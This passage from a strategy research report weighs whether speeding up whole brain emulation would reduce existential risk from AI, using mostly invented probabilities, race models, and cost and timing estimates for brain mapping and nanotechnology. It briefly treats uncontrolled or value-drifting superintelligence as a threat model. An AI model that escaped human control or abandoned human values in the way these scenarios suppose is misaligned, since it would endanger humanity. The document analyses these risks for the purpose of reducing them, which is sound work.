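0.9 × (1 − *r*) > 0.7

which means that *r* must be below 22.2%. It isn't enough for emulations to make AI slightly safer. They have to remove more than a quarter of its risk just to make up for the danger of creating them. If they reduced it to 25%, the chance of surviving both transitions would be 67.5%, and it would have been better to build AI directly.

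More generally, if developing AI first carries risk *a* and creating emulations carries risk *e*, developing emulations first lowers the total risk only if the later risk from AI is below (*a* − *e*) ÷ (1 − *e*). The next table keeps *e* at 10% and varies *a*.

| Risk if designed AI comes first | Later AI risk must be below | Reduction needed |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 5.6% | 9.4 points |
| 30% | 22.2% | 7.8 points |
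| 60% | 55.6% | 4.4 points |
| 86% | 84.4% | 1.6 points |

The more dangerous designed AI is, the less emulations have to reduce its risk to offset the risk they add. If humans would probably fail to control AI anyway, adding an earlier risk raises the total only a little. This is why Bostrom included pessimism about humans' ability to control AI among his conditions for promoting emulation.

The last row roughly matches an estimate from a two-day workshop that the Singularity Institute held after the 2011 Singularity Summit. The workshop report gave "a roughly 14% chance of win" if designed AI came first, as quoted in *What is the value of strategy vs. object-level progress*, an online discussion of the report. If a failure to win counts as an existential catastrophe, the risk is 86%, and emulations would need to reduce it by less than two points. The report admitted that its method of collecting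 opinions had many shortcomings, so the 14% is weak evidence about AI, but it shows how heavily the case for emulation depends on how dangerous the alternative is.

Emulations might never build AI. If there is a 50% chance that they never will, emulation first is safer as long as the later risk if they do build it is below 44.4%. But a permanent halt might require a government that nobody can remove, and Salamon lists totalitarianism among the stable states such a world could end up in. If humanity lost most of its potential that way, the halt would itself be an existential catastrophe.

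The years between the two transitions could also be dangerous. Salamon shares Shulman's worries about ruthless competition and about copies of one person seizing power. If these dangers added another 10% risk before anyone built AI, the later AI risk would have to fall below 13.6%.

### Why the second transition might be safer

Bostrom gave several reasons to expect emulations to handle AI better than we would. Many fast-thinking emulations would already exist, so the new AI would be less of a shock. An AI is probably easier to control when its controllers are closer to it in ability. If the emulations were also smarter than humans, they would be more likely to solve the technical problems. And the group that led in emulation might extend its lead far enough to develop AI without much interference from rivals.

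Eth adds that emulations could help teach an AI human values. One proposed method is to let the AI observe people and then correct its behaviour, but humans can give only limited feedback. An emulation running a thousand times faster than a person could provide a thousand years' worth of feedback in one year. He also argues that if a team of highly competent emulations can't build a safe AI, ordinary humans are even less likely to succeed.

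But emulations would also speed up dangerous research. Critics raised this objection in 2010, and it came up again in the discussion of the workshop report. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an unsafe AI takes 20 years of work to build and a safe one takes 60. At a thousand times human speed, the unsafe AI would still be finished first, in about a week rather than three.

Speed does shorten the time that someone who wants the safe version has to keep everyone from building the unsafe one, from forty years to about two weeks. A country whose rivals have no emulations might manage this easily. If the rivals have emulations that run just as fast, an agreement to wait still lasts only two weeks on the calendar, but the emulated researchers have to keep to it for forty years of their own experience. So the benefit depends heavily on who controls the fast emulations.

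In *What is the value of strategy vs. object-level progress*, one participant argued that a group in sole control of emulation would have little reason to rush into building AI, since it would already have most of the power AI could give it. Another replied that there was "no strong reason but natural stupidity" to rush. He took this as an argument for developing some theory of safe AI beforehand, so that a decision to wait would seem respectable. He also thought that a careful group was unlikely to win control of emulation. The argument seems weakest here, because worrying about AI gives a group no advantage in scanning brains.

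Bostrom thought that emulation probably reduces the risk of the first transition, but that the overall effect is unclear once the second is added. Eth reads him as leaning towards designed AI first. The argument is that humanity will eventually have to face designed AI, which is ultimately the most powerful kind, and that if it arrives first and goes well, emulation can follow without adding much danger. Eth grants that this argument has some merit, and agrees that the move from emulation to AI would be riskier than the arrival of emulation. He still prefers emulation first because he expects emulations to make that later move much safer. He gives no probabilities, so we can't tell from his argument whether they would make it safe enough.

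### Would emulations keep human values?

The answer depends partly on how emulations change themselves. Nobody knows which changes to a brain would make it more intelligent, but trial and error is easy with software. Someone could copy an emulation many times, alter each copy at random, keep the ones that do best on difficult problems and repeat. This selects for intelligence but not for values, so the values can drift. Enough rounds could produce a superintelligence that no longer cares about people.

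A long gap between rounds could limit this by giving each improved generation time to work out how to preserve its values in the next. The emulations could also stop after a modest gain and use their greater intelligence to design AI carefully. Both plans fail if a less patient group carries on, so they are more likely to work if one body controls the technology or regulates it closely. Testing whether a mind has become cleverer also takes time, because the mind has to attempt hard problems. This delay would give unmodified emulations running at the same speed a chance to notice what was happening, though they would need the power to stop it.

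The first people to become emulations may not be the most cautious. Early scanning will probably destroy the brain and may not work, which would attract people willing to take large risks. Those who then experiment on themselves must also be willing to create many psychologically damaged copies. Eth is more optimistic because he thinks more people would want to scan someone much more ethical than themselves than would want to scan someone much less ethical, especially during intense public debate about the choice.

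He accepts that this might not survive a competitive market. In Hanson's book *The Age of Em*, emulations do almost all work, and employers mostly copy the most profitable workers. Hanson expects these workers to be smarter, more patient and less prone to mistakes than most people today, and perhaps more law-abiding and better at preparing for disasters. Eth thinks these qualities would make AI research safer, but the competition that produced them might also lead firms to treat safeguards as optional. Hanson's scenario also requires a fairly long period of emulation before designed AI, which is hard to count on if emulations are good enough at research to develop AI quickly.

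Critics in the 2010 discussion objected that ordinary human values are bad enough. Power often corrupts people, and one commenter argued that evolution favoured those who were good at gaining and exploiting it. Another said that even the friendliest person can be abusive on a bad day. A defender of emulation replied that we at least know a lot about human behaviour, while the first designed AI could be almost anything. Institutions could also use copying to keep good motives stable.

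Salamon points out that "Big Brother" could use that safeguard just as well, repeatedly restoring minds from a saved copy to preserve whatever goals he wanted. The reply is more convincing about extinction than about permanent dictatorship, since even corrupt rulers usually want some people alive.

The 2010 proposal conceded that human malice could also make a failed emulation transition worse than extinction. If such a failure were worth −50 on average instead of 0, while survival was still worth 100 and a failed AI transition 0, emulation first would have the higher expected value only with a later AI risk below 16.7%.

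An emulation might not be very human even at the start. If researchers can't measure some part of how neurons change, they could use machine learning to fill the gap, training the model until its overall behaviour looks right. Finding learning rules that work is much easier than finding the ones the brain uses. The emulation might resemble the original person for thirty seconds, then gradually diverge as the artificial rules took over. Researchers could avoid this by leaving out learning altogether, but an emulation that couldn't form lasting memories or new ideas would be of little use for designing safe AI.

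### The cost of helping neuromorphic AI

Work on emulation may also help people build neuromorphic AI. Eth plots the safety of an AI against its likeness to a human brain and gets a J-shaped curve, in which neuromorphic AI is the least safe, designed AI is somewhat safer and emulation is the safest. Emulation research has to pass through the least safe part of the curve before it reaches emulation.

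The earlier example valued the neuromorphic path at 50. Suppose it is worth 60, also an invented number, with designed AI still at 70 and emulation at 90. Each percentage point of probability that moves from designed AI to neuromorphic AI lowers the expected value by 0.1, and each point that moves to emulation raises it by 0.2. Two points gained by neuromorphic AI therefore cancel one gained by emulation, so a research programme raises the expected value only if emulation gets more than a third of the probability it takes from designed AI.

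The second transition, from emulation to AI, makes this harder. If creating emulations carries a 10% risk, the path is worth 90 only if the AI they later build adds no risk. If that AI adds a 10% risk, the path is worth 81. Each percentage point of probability that emulation gains then adds only 0.11 to the expected value, and a gain of 1.1 points for neuromorphic AI cancels it. To break even, the programme would need to move almost half of the probability it shifts to emulation.

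The 2011 workshop report apparently expected neuromorphic AI to arrive before emulation. A participant in *What is the value of strategy vs. object-level progress* doubted this, arguing that a good model of a neuron is still a long way from an intelligent system, just as a transistor is. The reply was that evolution has already adapted neurons for building intelligence, and that the brain is a working example of how to connect them. Some parts of the brain are also simpler than others, so researchers will probably be able to simulate those parts before the whole brain.

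Some neuroscientists hope for this kind of transfer. *Bridging Brains and AI*, from the BRAIN Initiative at the US National Institutes of Health, describes a workshop where a key message was that researchers should look for clues in natural intelligence. Foresight Institute's *Neurotechnology Workshop* lists insights into building more human-like artificial general intelligence among the possible benefits of neurotechnology. Neuroscience and AI have so far been only loosely connected, but researchers close to emulating a brain would know far more about how it works than anyone does today. The past may therefore be a poor guide to how much they would help AI developers.

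Even scanning may be riskier than it seemed in the previous section, because developers could train artificial neural networks to reproduce recordings of brain activity. The networks could then gain some of the brain's abilities without the developers understanding them. It is unclear how well this would work, because evolution fitted the brain's design to the peculiarities of real neurons, and parts of that design may be useless in an artificial network.

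### When partial success does harm

If critics are right that the intermediate results mainly help AI developers, emulation research has negative value until it is almost complete. Suppose a programme has a 10% chance of success, in which case it moves five points of probability from designed AI to emulation. Otherwise it stalls and moves two points from designed AI to neuromorphic AI. With values of 60 for neuromorphic AI, 70 for designed AI and 90 for emulation, success adds 1.0 and failure subtracts 0.2. The expected effect is 0.1 × 1.0 − 0.9 × 0.2 = −0.08, so the programme does harm on average, even though the gain from success is five times the loss from failure. With these numbers, it needs at least a one-in-six chance of success to break even.

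One response is to keep the work secret until the emulation is finished. The critics doubt that such a large, long project could avoid leaks, since staff leave and even the news that something is possible helps competitors. Another response is to copy the brain without trying to understand it. But a group that can copy a whole brain can presumably copy a small piece of one much earlier, and AI developers might find that piece useful. These objections are plausible, but they depend on partial emulations being powerful. If most of a brain's intelligence appears only when nearly all its parts are in place, a half-finished emulation would do little harm.

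Eth recommends speeding up emulation only if this doesn't make neuromorphic AI more likely to come first. He thinks developing nanoscale neural probes could meet this condition. He expects emulation to need them because so much of the brain's processing happens within cells. Neuromorphic AI may not need them, since its designers can borrow a general principle from the brain and fill the gaps with their own algorithms.

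However, the probes would also help neuromorphic AI relative to designed AI. Eth expects emulation and neuromorphic AI to arrive fairly close together because they use similar knowledge, whereas designed AI could arrive at a very different time. In his view, a speedup of a few years is therefore more likely to change whether emulation or neuromorphic AI comes first than whether neuromorphic AI comes before designed AI.

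For example, suppose there is a 20% chance that some brain-based technology arrives before designed AI, and that emulation comes first in a quarter of those cases. Emulation then has a 5% chance of coming first and neuromorphic AI has a 15% chance. If the probes raise the overall chance to 24% and emulation's share to half, each has a 12% chance. Neuromorphic AI becomes less likely, and the expected value of the future rises from 69.5 to 71.2. But if the probes mainly help brain-based technology in general, raising its chance to 30% while emulation's share stays at a quarter, the expected value falls to 69.25. All these figures are invented, and Eth has no measurements to show which case is more realistic. His condition is useful, but it's hard to know in advance whether a given grant meets it.

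The participants in the 2011 workshop concluded that people should not speed up emulation. They treated timing as the tiebreaker, because work on emulation would, if anything, bring superintelligence sooner and leave less time to prepare. Someone asked whether the same reasoning meant that people should not speed up designed AI either, and the answer was yes. Their conclusion is therefore compatible with emulation being the safer technology. It is also compatible with funding parts of emulation research that give AI developers little help.

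Interest in emulation has since revived because many people expect AI sooner. Foresight Institute's *2024 Foresight Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop* (2024) gives this as the reason for considering whether neurotechnology could arrive early enough to reduce the danger. But according to the announcement for its previous workshop (Foresight Institute, 2023), the plan depends on AI not arriving extremely soon, on a concerted effort being able to speed up emulation significantly, and on that effort not creating other risks or ethical problems. Shorter forecasts make the first condition harder to meet, and a rushed programme may have more trouble with the third. The 2026 estimates put general AI years away and human emulation decades away, which suggests that the first two conditions are already in doubt.

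Salamon also raised the possibility that a partly controlled AI could help people complete emulation, and the emulations could then build a more sophisticated AI. This avoids having to do all the neuroscience first, but it adds a third transition. If the partly controlled AI carried a 5% risk and creating emulations still carried 10%, the final AI would have to carry a risk below 18.1% for the total risk to be lower than the original 30%.

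## How does uncertainty over which technology arrives first change the value of research?

So far, this report has given each technology a fixed chance of arriving first and has mostly ignored dates. Dates matter because research takes time. Rules for managing brain emulations may be useless if designed AI arrives first, and they are not much more useful if emulation arrives first but two years before anyone finishes writing them.

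### A race between two technologies

The simplest way to bring in dates is to treat arrival as a race. Let technology A arrive at a constant rate *a* and technology B at a constant rate *b*. A rate of 10% a year means roughly a 10% chance of arriving in any year, provided it hasn't arrived already. If the two are independent, the probability that neither has arrived after *t* years is *e*^(−(*a* + *b*)*t*). B comes first if it arrives at a moment when neither has arrived yet, and adding up the chance of this over all possible moments gives

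probability that B comes first = *b* ÷ (*a* + *b*)

Suppose, for illustration, that A's rate is 10% a year and B's is 1%. The probability that B comes first is then 1/11, or 9.1%. Doubling B's rate or halving A's raises this to 16.7%, because the probability depends only on the ratio between the rates. But the two changes affect timing differently. The average wait for the first arrival, 1 ÷ (*a* + *b*), is initially about nine years. It falls to just over eight years if B speeds up, and rises to nearly seventeen if A slows down.

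The length of the wait matters to anyone preparing for B. If preparation takes five years, it has its full value only if neither technology arrives during those years and B then comes first. The probability that neither arrives within five years is *e*^(−0.11 × 5), or 57.7%. Multiplying this by the 9.1% chance that B comes first gives a 5.2% chance that the preparation has its full value.

| Change | B comes first | B comes first, after preparation is complete |
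|---|---|---|
| None | 9.1% | 5.2% |
| B's rate doubles | 16.7% | 9.1% |
| A's rate halves | 16.7% | 12.3% |

Slowing A therefore helps someone preparing for B more than speeding up B does, even though both changes make B equally likely to come first.

The earlier formula for the value of preparation, *p*(*V* − *D*)*x*, multiplied the gain by the probability of the path. If preparation takes time, *p* should instead be the probability that the path comes first and the preparation is finished before it arrives. With five years of preparation, this is 5.2% for B rather than 9.1%, and 52.4% for A rather than 90.9%, so preparation for A is still ten times as likely to be useful. The need to finish in time changes the comparison only if one kind of preparation takes longer than the other. If preparing for B took ten years and preparing for A still took five, the probability for B would fall to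 3.0%, and preparation for A would be about seventeen times as likely to be useful.

Nobody knows the true rates, and this uncertainty raises the chance that the slower technology arrives first. Suppose A's rate is equally likely to be 2% or 18% a year, an average of 10%. B comes first with probability 33.3% in the slow case and 5.3% in the fast case, so its overall chance is 19.3%, more than twice what it would be if A's rate were known to be 10%. The chance that five years of preparation for B proves useful also rises, to 15.4%, and more than nine-tenths of that comes from the slow case. Someone preparing for B should therefore plan mainly for a world in which A turns out to be hard to develop.

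### What constant rates leave out

A constant rate implies that a technology is as likely to arrive next year as in any later year. This describes emulation poorly, because emulation has to pass through several stages. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) found in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* that nobody has yet recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once, and that even in the roundworm *C. elegans* the best recordings cover about half. An adult fruit fly has about 140,000 neurons, a mouse 70 million and a human 86 billion.

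Suppose human emulation can't arrive for twenty years and then arrives at a rate of 5% a year, while designed AI arrives at a rate of 10% a year throughout. The probability that designed AI doesn't arrive in the first twenty years is 13.5%, and emulation comes first in one third of those cases, so it comes first with probability 4.5%. Five years of preparation starting now would always be finished in time, so the chance that it is useful is also 4.5%. This is close to the 5.2% in the first example, but here preparation can't finish late, and almost all the risk is that emulation doesn't come first. Preparation could also start much later and still be finished in time.

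The technologies also share inputs, such as computing hardware, which could speed up both designed AI and emulation if it became cheaper. If both arrival rates doubled, B would still come first with probability 9.1%, but the chance that five years of preparation for B proves useful would fall from 5.2% to 3.0%.

One technology can also speed up another. *Building Brains on a Computer*, a 2026 essay by Schons, describes PATHFINDER, an AI tool from Google Research that traces neurons through brain images and reduces the human work of correcting errors by a factor of about 80. AI that models proteins may similarly help people build molecular machines, which could eventually make more powerful computers and so bring more advanced AI sooner. In a race like this, *b* rises as A gets closer and may jump once A arrives. This makes B more likely to arrive early, but much of the added probability comes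 from cases in which A arrived first.

### When early research loses its value

If A arrives first, it can make the problem that B researchers were working on irrelevant. The most obvious case is A causing extinction, but it can also happen when things go well, such as when a superintelligence takes control of dangerous manufacturing. The forum post *The future will be weirder than that* gives a more ordinary example, in which workshops that teach people to use AI become less useful as AI gets easier to work with, and pointless once it surpasses human workers.

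A can also leave the problem unsolved but make the work take far less labor to redo. This has already happened on a small scale in brain mapping. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, researchers working on the first complete images of an adult fly brain in 2018 needed an average of 11.2 person-hours to reconstruct each neuron. A later project used automated tracing and needed about 19 minutes of human checking per neuron, roughly 35 times less.

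Mapping a mouse brain may also be getting cheaper. Schons reports that in 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a medical research charity, estimated that imaging a mouse brain would cost $200–300 million and correcting the traced neurons would cost another $7–21 billion. If PATHFINDER's eightyfold saving applied to all the corrections, they would cost about $90–260 million. In that case, a funder who had paid for correction by hand in 2023 would have spent billions on work that soon became far cheaper.

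The images from 2018 kept more of their value than the manual tracing, because the team that published the complete wiring diagram in 2024 worked from the same images. Data from physical experiments may generally stay useful longer than analysis, because even a very capable AI has to wait for cells to grow and microscopes to run. But data can also become obsolete if the researchers didn't know what they needed to record.

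If another technology arrives first, research that is easy to redo can have a much higher expected value than research that becomes irrelevant. Suppose, in the first example, that five years of research on B keeps a share *s* of its value if A comes first. Its expected value is then 5.2% + 52.4% × *s* of its full value. If A makes the work irrelevant, *s* is zero. If a tenth of the value survives, the total doubles to 10.5%, because A is ten times as likely to come first. If only a hundredth survives, the total rises by half a percentage point. A funder should therefore ask what a much more capable researcher would still find useful in research on the slower technology before dismissing it.

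Some research is also useful before either technology arrives. *Digital people could make AI safer* accepts that the small chance of emulation coming first counts against working on it, but points out that the neuroscience involved might produce useful brain-computer interfaces much sooner. That benefit doesn't depend on emulation arriving first, though the interfaces would still have to come early enough to matter.

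### Nanotechnology before or after AI

Snodin (2022), in *My thoughts on nanotechnology strategy research as an EA cause area*, tried to put numbers on this kind of race for nanotechnology. He defined "advanced nanotechnology" as atomically precise manufacturing together with other nanoscale technologies of similar power. He had a relevant PhD and had spent about nine months working on the subject full-time, but he described his estimates as unstable guesses, so they are best read as one informed person's view in 2022.

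Snodin gave a 20–70% chance that a sufficiently advanced civilisation could build the technology. A race with constant arrival rates doesn't fit this estimate, because it assumes that every technology would eventually arrive, and this one may be impossible. If the chance that it is possible is below 50%, it also has no median arrival date, because the probability that it has arrived never reaches 50%. Snodin therefore gave a median only on the assumption that the technology is feasible, and put it at around 2110.

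Progress had been slow. He guessed that researchers had come perhaps a tenth of the way in 35 years, and noted that they could move individual atoms with scanning microscopes little better than IBM could when it first demonstrated this in 1989. He thought that most of the well-directed funding, between $10 million and $100 million a year, was going to this approach, which he considered less promising than building with proteins and DNA. The specialists Open Philanthropy had interviewed in 2015 were divided. Drexler and two others favoured biological materials, while the physicist Philip Moriarty was more enthusiastic about moving atoms directly.

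Snodin put the chance of advanced nanotechnology by 2040 at 4–5%. This combines a 1–2% chance that it arrives without transformative AI coming first and about a 3% chance that it arrives after transformative AI. He got the second figure by multiplying a 16% chance of transformative AI by 2040, a 50% chance that nanotechnology is feasible and a 40% chance that it would follow before 2040 if both were true.

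He worded the 1–2% estimate in three different ways. At the start of the post, it is the chance of arrival "in the absence of transformative AI". A later summary assumes that nanotechnology comes before transformative AI, which sounds like a conditional probability. In the full discussion, it is the chance that nanotechnology arrives by 2040 without transformative AI arriving first. He presumably meant this last version, since he added the estimate to the 3% and only this version can properly be added to it.

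Suppose nanotechnology has a 10% chance (an invented figure) of ever arriving before transformative AI, and a 1–2% chance of doing so by 2040. If we assume that nanotechnology comes first, its chance of arriving by 2040 rises to 10–20%. The 1–2% already accounts for the possibility that AI comes first, so multiplying it by 10% again would undervalue the research by a factor of ten.

On Snodin's figures, if nanotechnology arrives by 2040, it will probably be because transformative AI helped build it. He thought, without much confidence, that strategy work done beforehand would be much less useful in that case. 80,000 Hours' profile of the problem similarly suggests that work done now might not be relevant if automated research produces the technology. The profile repeats his estimates of 4–5% and 20–70%, so it doesn't independently support them.

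He invited readers to substitute their own chance of transformative AI. His 16% looks low compared with the more recent expectation, described earlier, of general AI within five to ten years. If the chance were, say, 60%, and the other two numbers stayed the same, nanotechnology would have a 12% chance of arriving after transformative AI but by 2040. Its chance of arriving first would presumably fall, since it would have less time to do so. Expecting AI sooner can therefore make nanotechnology by 2040 more likely while making research on it today less valuable.

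### Why work on something with a 1–2% chance?

Snodin nevertheless wanted two or three people to be spending at least half their time on nanotechnology strategy within three years, partly because the technology's effects could be so large. He gave a 70% chance that it would have very dramatic consequences if it arrived within twenty years and before transformative AI. Multiplying this by the 1–2% chance of such an arrival gives roughly a 1% chance of very dramatic effects by 2040.

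Another reason was that hardly anyone was doing the work. He estimated that at any time in the previous five years, people who shared his concern for the long-term future were doing the equivalent of at most one half-time researcher's work. The first few people to work on it might therefore find useful things that nobody had looked for. For example, he proposed asking informed people what they would do if they knew the technology was coming in 2032, and keeping their answers as a plan in case the technology suddenly looked closer.

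The obvious objection to early research is that it would be better to wait. Snodin expected the technology to develop visibly for a long time before it arrived, probably with private companies and university groups working on it openly, so he favoured a small effort now, with careful monitoring, over a large one. But a large effort later can't always replace a small one now. If each step depends on the one before, ten people who start late may not catch up with two who started early. Newcomers also need time to learn the subject.

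The warning may also be shortest in the cases where early work is most valuable. Snodin pointed out that if the technology arrives within twenty years, progress has probably been surprisingly fast. A funder who relies on the typical amount of warning may therefore start too late in those cases.

This supports preparation rather than steering. He thought speeding up nanotechnology was probably harmful, because its effects were so uncertain and faster progress might be hard to reverse. He also ranked the work slightly below AI safety, AI governance and biological risk for someone equally suited to all of them. 80,000 Hours asks for somewhat more, at least two or three people working full time. Both proposals are small enough that a 1% chance of dramatic effects might justify them, but that chance wouldn't justify making nanotechnology a leading priority.

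### Where the nine days come from

Emulation is a more detailed example of research that AI could redo. In the calculation described earlier, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimated that $100 million would bring the first emulation forward by 0.3 months, or nine days. The aggregator Pulse Augur lists the author as djbinder, a LessWrong username.

To get this figure, djbinder estimated how much time the whole field's work before human-level AI would save afterwards, then credited the grant with a fraction of that time equal to its share of the field's spending.

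| Human-level AI arrives in | Other emulation spending before then | The grant's share | Months saved by the whole field | Months saved by the grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $100 million | 50% | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 5 years | $250 million | 30% | 1 | 0.3 |
| 10 years | $600 million | 15% | 2 | 0.3 |
| 20 years | $3 billion | 3% | 3 | 0.1 |

If AI takes longer to arrive, the field has time to produce more useful results, but the grant becomes a smaller part of the total. These effects nearly cancel for the first three dates, so the estimate stays close to 0.3 months. The estimate assumes that the grant achieves an average share of the field's results. A grant for important work that nobody else was doing could save more time, and one that the field couldn't absorb would save less.

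The savings are small because djbinder expects AI to do most of the intellectual work very quickly, leaving only steps that take physical time. Learning how neurons change would take 3–12 months, partly because each batch of laboratory neurons needs 1–3 months to mature. Testing the method on a mouse would take 2–4 months, and scanning and reconstructing a human brain would take another 2–4. If these steps must happen in sequence, they would take 7–20 months in total, and the calculation uses 12.

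The nine days then matter only if a halt to AI development would otherwise collapse just before the emulations were ready. We can apply the earlier formula for a race, except that emulation now takes a fixed twelve months. Nine days can raise the chance that emulation arrives before the halt collapses by at most 0.9 percentage points, and the gain is largest when the halt lasts twelve months on average.

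The calculation uses a lower figure of 0.3%. The formula gives this figure if the halt lasts either about three and a half months or about seven years on average, and a higher figure for any average length in between. So 0.3% is a fairly cautious choice, but even the most favourable collapse rate would only triple it.

Under the same model, a funder could do more by strengthening the halt. If the halt has a one-in-twelve chance of collapsing each month, it outlasts the work on emulation with probability 36.8%. Reducing that monthly chance by a tenth raises this to 40.7%. The gain of 3.9 percentage points is more than four times the largest possible gain from nine days. Nobody has estimated what such a reduction would cost, and the cost might be far more than $100 million. But a longer halt would also help with any other safety work that needed time.

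### How much depends on the two guesses of 10%?

The final estimate of 0.3 basis points per billion dollars also depends on two guesses, a 10% chance that emulations would be useful and a 10% chance that world politics would permit a halt. If both were 50%, the favourable world would have a 25% chance instead of 1%, and the estimate would be 7.5 basis points per billion dollars.

That would be enough to reverse the conclusion. Someone who accepted the same estimates of how fast emulation could arrive, but put both guesses at 50%, would find the $100 million grant five times as cost-effective as the $10 million grant that djbinder thought might be worth making. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on whether emulations would be useful and whether a halt is possible, and the second guess is much less well argued than the first.

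The main argument against emulations being useful is that they would be slow and expensive. djbinder estimates that each would need 10,000–40,000 high-end AI chips and cost $20,000–80,000 an hour to run. It could run at perhaps five times human speed. The simulation has to update every neuron for each tenth of a millisecond of simulated time, and all the chips have to finish one step before any can begin the next. With 20,000 chips, each would handle about 4.3 million neurons and need about 11 microseconds per step for the neurons alone. Five times human speed allows 20 microseconds per step, but ten times allows only 10.

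The argument that a country with a four-year lead could give its emulated researchers four thousand years to solve AI safety assumes that they think a thousand times faster than humans. At five times human speed they would get only twenty years, which would greatly weaken the argument. There would also be few of them, since 1% of the AI chips forecast for the end of 2027 could run only about fifty emulations. Later hardware might be much faster, and simplified emulations might need less of it. But a funder who gives emulation a 50% chance of being useful should have some reason to expect such improvements, or a use for a few dozen people thinking at roughly normal speed.

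### Checking the timing and the costs

djbinder relied mainly on the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, and the report supports the claim that human emulation is a long way off. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that recording all the neurons of a mouse at useful speeds will remain infeasible with any technology now in view, because light scatters in deep tissue. Researchers would have to infer how the neurons behave from their structure and molecules, which remains an unsolved problem.

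In the accompanying essay, Schons, who led the work on the report, suggests about $1 billion for a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s and tens of billions for a human one by the late 2040s. He calls these figures optimistic and says they depend on first emulating a brain with fewer than a million neurons. Costs could easily be ten times higher, and the human emulation could take another 20 to 50 years. djbinder gives the mid-2040s as the earliest date in expert forecasts, and this later timeline makes emulation look even less likely to arrive before AI.

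Schons also expects the first emulations to be generic, because researchers will have to combine data from many individuals. The safety argument for emulation usually requires a copy of a particular person whom others trust, which would take even longer to develop.

The report and the essay both describe what people can do with present methods, so neither establishes whether a very capable AI would need only a year to finish the job. The 12 months is djbinder's own estimate, and it assumes that AI can learn to infer function from structure within a few months of experiments. If the job took three years instead, the most that nine days could add would fall to 0.3%, the figure already in the calculation.

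Some of the scanning figures are too favourable. djbinder writes that 20 electron microscopes "took roughly four years" to scan a mouse brain, but nobody has scanned a whole mouse brain in this detail. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the largest densely reconstructed piece is one cubic millimetre, about 0.2% of the brain. The Wellcome Trust estimated that the scan would take 20 microscopes about five years. According to the 2025 report, finishing in five years would take 40–50 microscopes, or 200–250 years of microscope time, compared with the 80 that djbinder used.

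Even 40–50 microscopes may be too few. The report bases this number on a five-year project in which two microscopes will image up to 10 cubic millimetres. A mouse brain is about 45 times as large, so imaging one in five years at the same rate would take about 90 microscopes. Fewer would be enough if the project's two microscopes finish well before the five years are over.

For imaging a human brain, djbinder prefers expansion microscopy, which swells the tissue so that ordinary light microscopes can see fine detail. The estimated cost is about $4 billion, roughly the price of 16,000 microscopes at $250,000 each. This estimate assumes that engineers can combine the speed of one existing system with the resolution of another. Zanichelli and colleagues say the fast system's resolution is far from sufficient to trace every neuron, though a new lens might bring it closer. The sharper system, unmodified,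 would take about 900,000 years of microscope time instead of 16,000.

The $4 billion also leaves out staff, chemicals and data storage. The 2025 report estimates that images of a human brain would fill 2–2.8 zettabytes, at least twice the amount behind djbinder's storage estimate. With djbinder's hundredfold compression and cloud prices, storage alone would cost roughly $5–7 billion a year, although buying the hardware would be much cheaper. Schons estimates that the first human wiring diagram would cost about $100 billion, a thousand times the current cost for a mouse. This is about 25 times the $4 billion, and more than he forecasts for a complete human emulation in the late 2040s, presumably because that forecast assumes costs will fall.

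These corrections make it less likely that anyone would complete an emulation during a halt, so they mostly strengthen the case against the grant. They don't directly change the figure of 0.3 basis points per billion, because the calculation doesn't include the price of the scan.

One claim in the essay supports a higher value for the grant. Schons believes that recent advances make it possible to map a whole mouse brain in about five years for $100 million, the size of the grant. djbinder says that a mouse can be scanned while AI is still working out how neurons change, so an early scan wouldn't save much time. But testing on a mouse is also a required step before a human scan. If having a map ready shortened the work by one month instead of nine days, the grant would be worth about 1 basis point per billion, close to the level that might justify funding.

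The map would save a month only if it records what an emulation needs. Electron microscopes show the shape of a neuron but reveal little about its molecules, and researchers don't yet know which molecules matter. A map made too early might leave out something essential, and then an AI would have to scan another mouse. Zanichelli and colleagues propose first finding out what is needed in worms, young zebrafish and fruit flies, where researchers can record activity, wiring and molecules from the same animal. Schons thinks an accurate emulation of a brain that small is possible within three to eight years. General AI may be five to ten years away, so waiting for that emulation might leave little or no time to map a mouse before general AI arrives.

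## Should effort go to the likeliest scenario or to the one where it matters most?

Emulation will probably not arrive before AI. This counts against working on it, but an unlikely scenario can still deserve effort if the effort would achieve enough there. In the online discussions of 2010, one participant thought humanity was substantially more likely to do well if it started with emulation than with designed AI. But the same participant reported an argument, heard from several others, that working on safe designed AI first might have the higher expected value "on the chance that it turns out to be easy".

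Leverage is the expected effect of a unit of effort if a particular scenario occurs. A scenario's priority is its probability multiplied by its leverage. A scenario with a 5% chance therefore has priority over one with a 50% chance if a unit of effort does more than ten times as much good in the less likely scenario.

### Safe anyway, lost anyway or undecided

If designed AI comes first, making it safe might be so easy that its developers would succeed without help, or so hard that they would fail however much help they had. Extra safety research does no good in either case. It helps only if a realistic amount of it could change the outcome.

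In the next table, which uses invented numbers, humanity has a 50% chance of surviving in the undecided worlds.

| First technology | Safe anyway | Lost anyway | Undecided | Overall chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designed AI | 10% | 70% | 20% | 20% |
| Emulation | 60% | 35% | 5% | 62.5% |

Suppose a grant for either technology would raise the chance of survival in that technology's undecided worlds from 50% to 60%. If designed AI comes first, its grant adds 20% × 10 = 2 percentage points to the chance of survival. If emulation comes first, its grant adds only 5% × 10 = 0.5 percentage points. Although humanity is three times as likely to survive if emulation comes first, emulation would have to be four times as likely as designed AI to come first for the two grants to be worth the same.

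So the 2010 argument holds only if making AI safe is easy enough for a few more researchers to solve, but hard enough that the developers wouldn't have solved it without them.

The level of risk alone is little help in judging how much research could reduce it. A 50% risk might mean that every possible world has an even chance of catastrophe, which research could lower. It might also mean that half of all possible worlds will be safe and the other half lost, whatever researchers do.

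In *What timelines to act on*, Delaney mentions a "logistic success curve", a model in which work multiplies the odds of survival. If a project raises the odds by a tenth, it adds 2.4 percentage points when the chance of survival is 50%, 0.9 when it is 10%, and only 0.1 when it is 1%. This suggests that scenarios near 50% are the best ones to work on, provided that 50% is the chance of survival within one world. An analyst who says 50% may only be unsure which of two worlds we live in, each with its outcome already settled.

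### Two ways to improve the future

Most people who have tried to estimate leverage compare dates rather than technologies. They ask whether to prepare for advanced AI that arrives soon ("short timelines") or much later ("long timelines"). The fullest treatment is Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note by Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor. They consider three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045.

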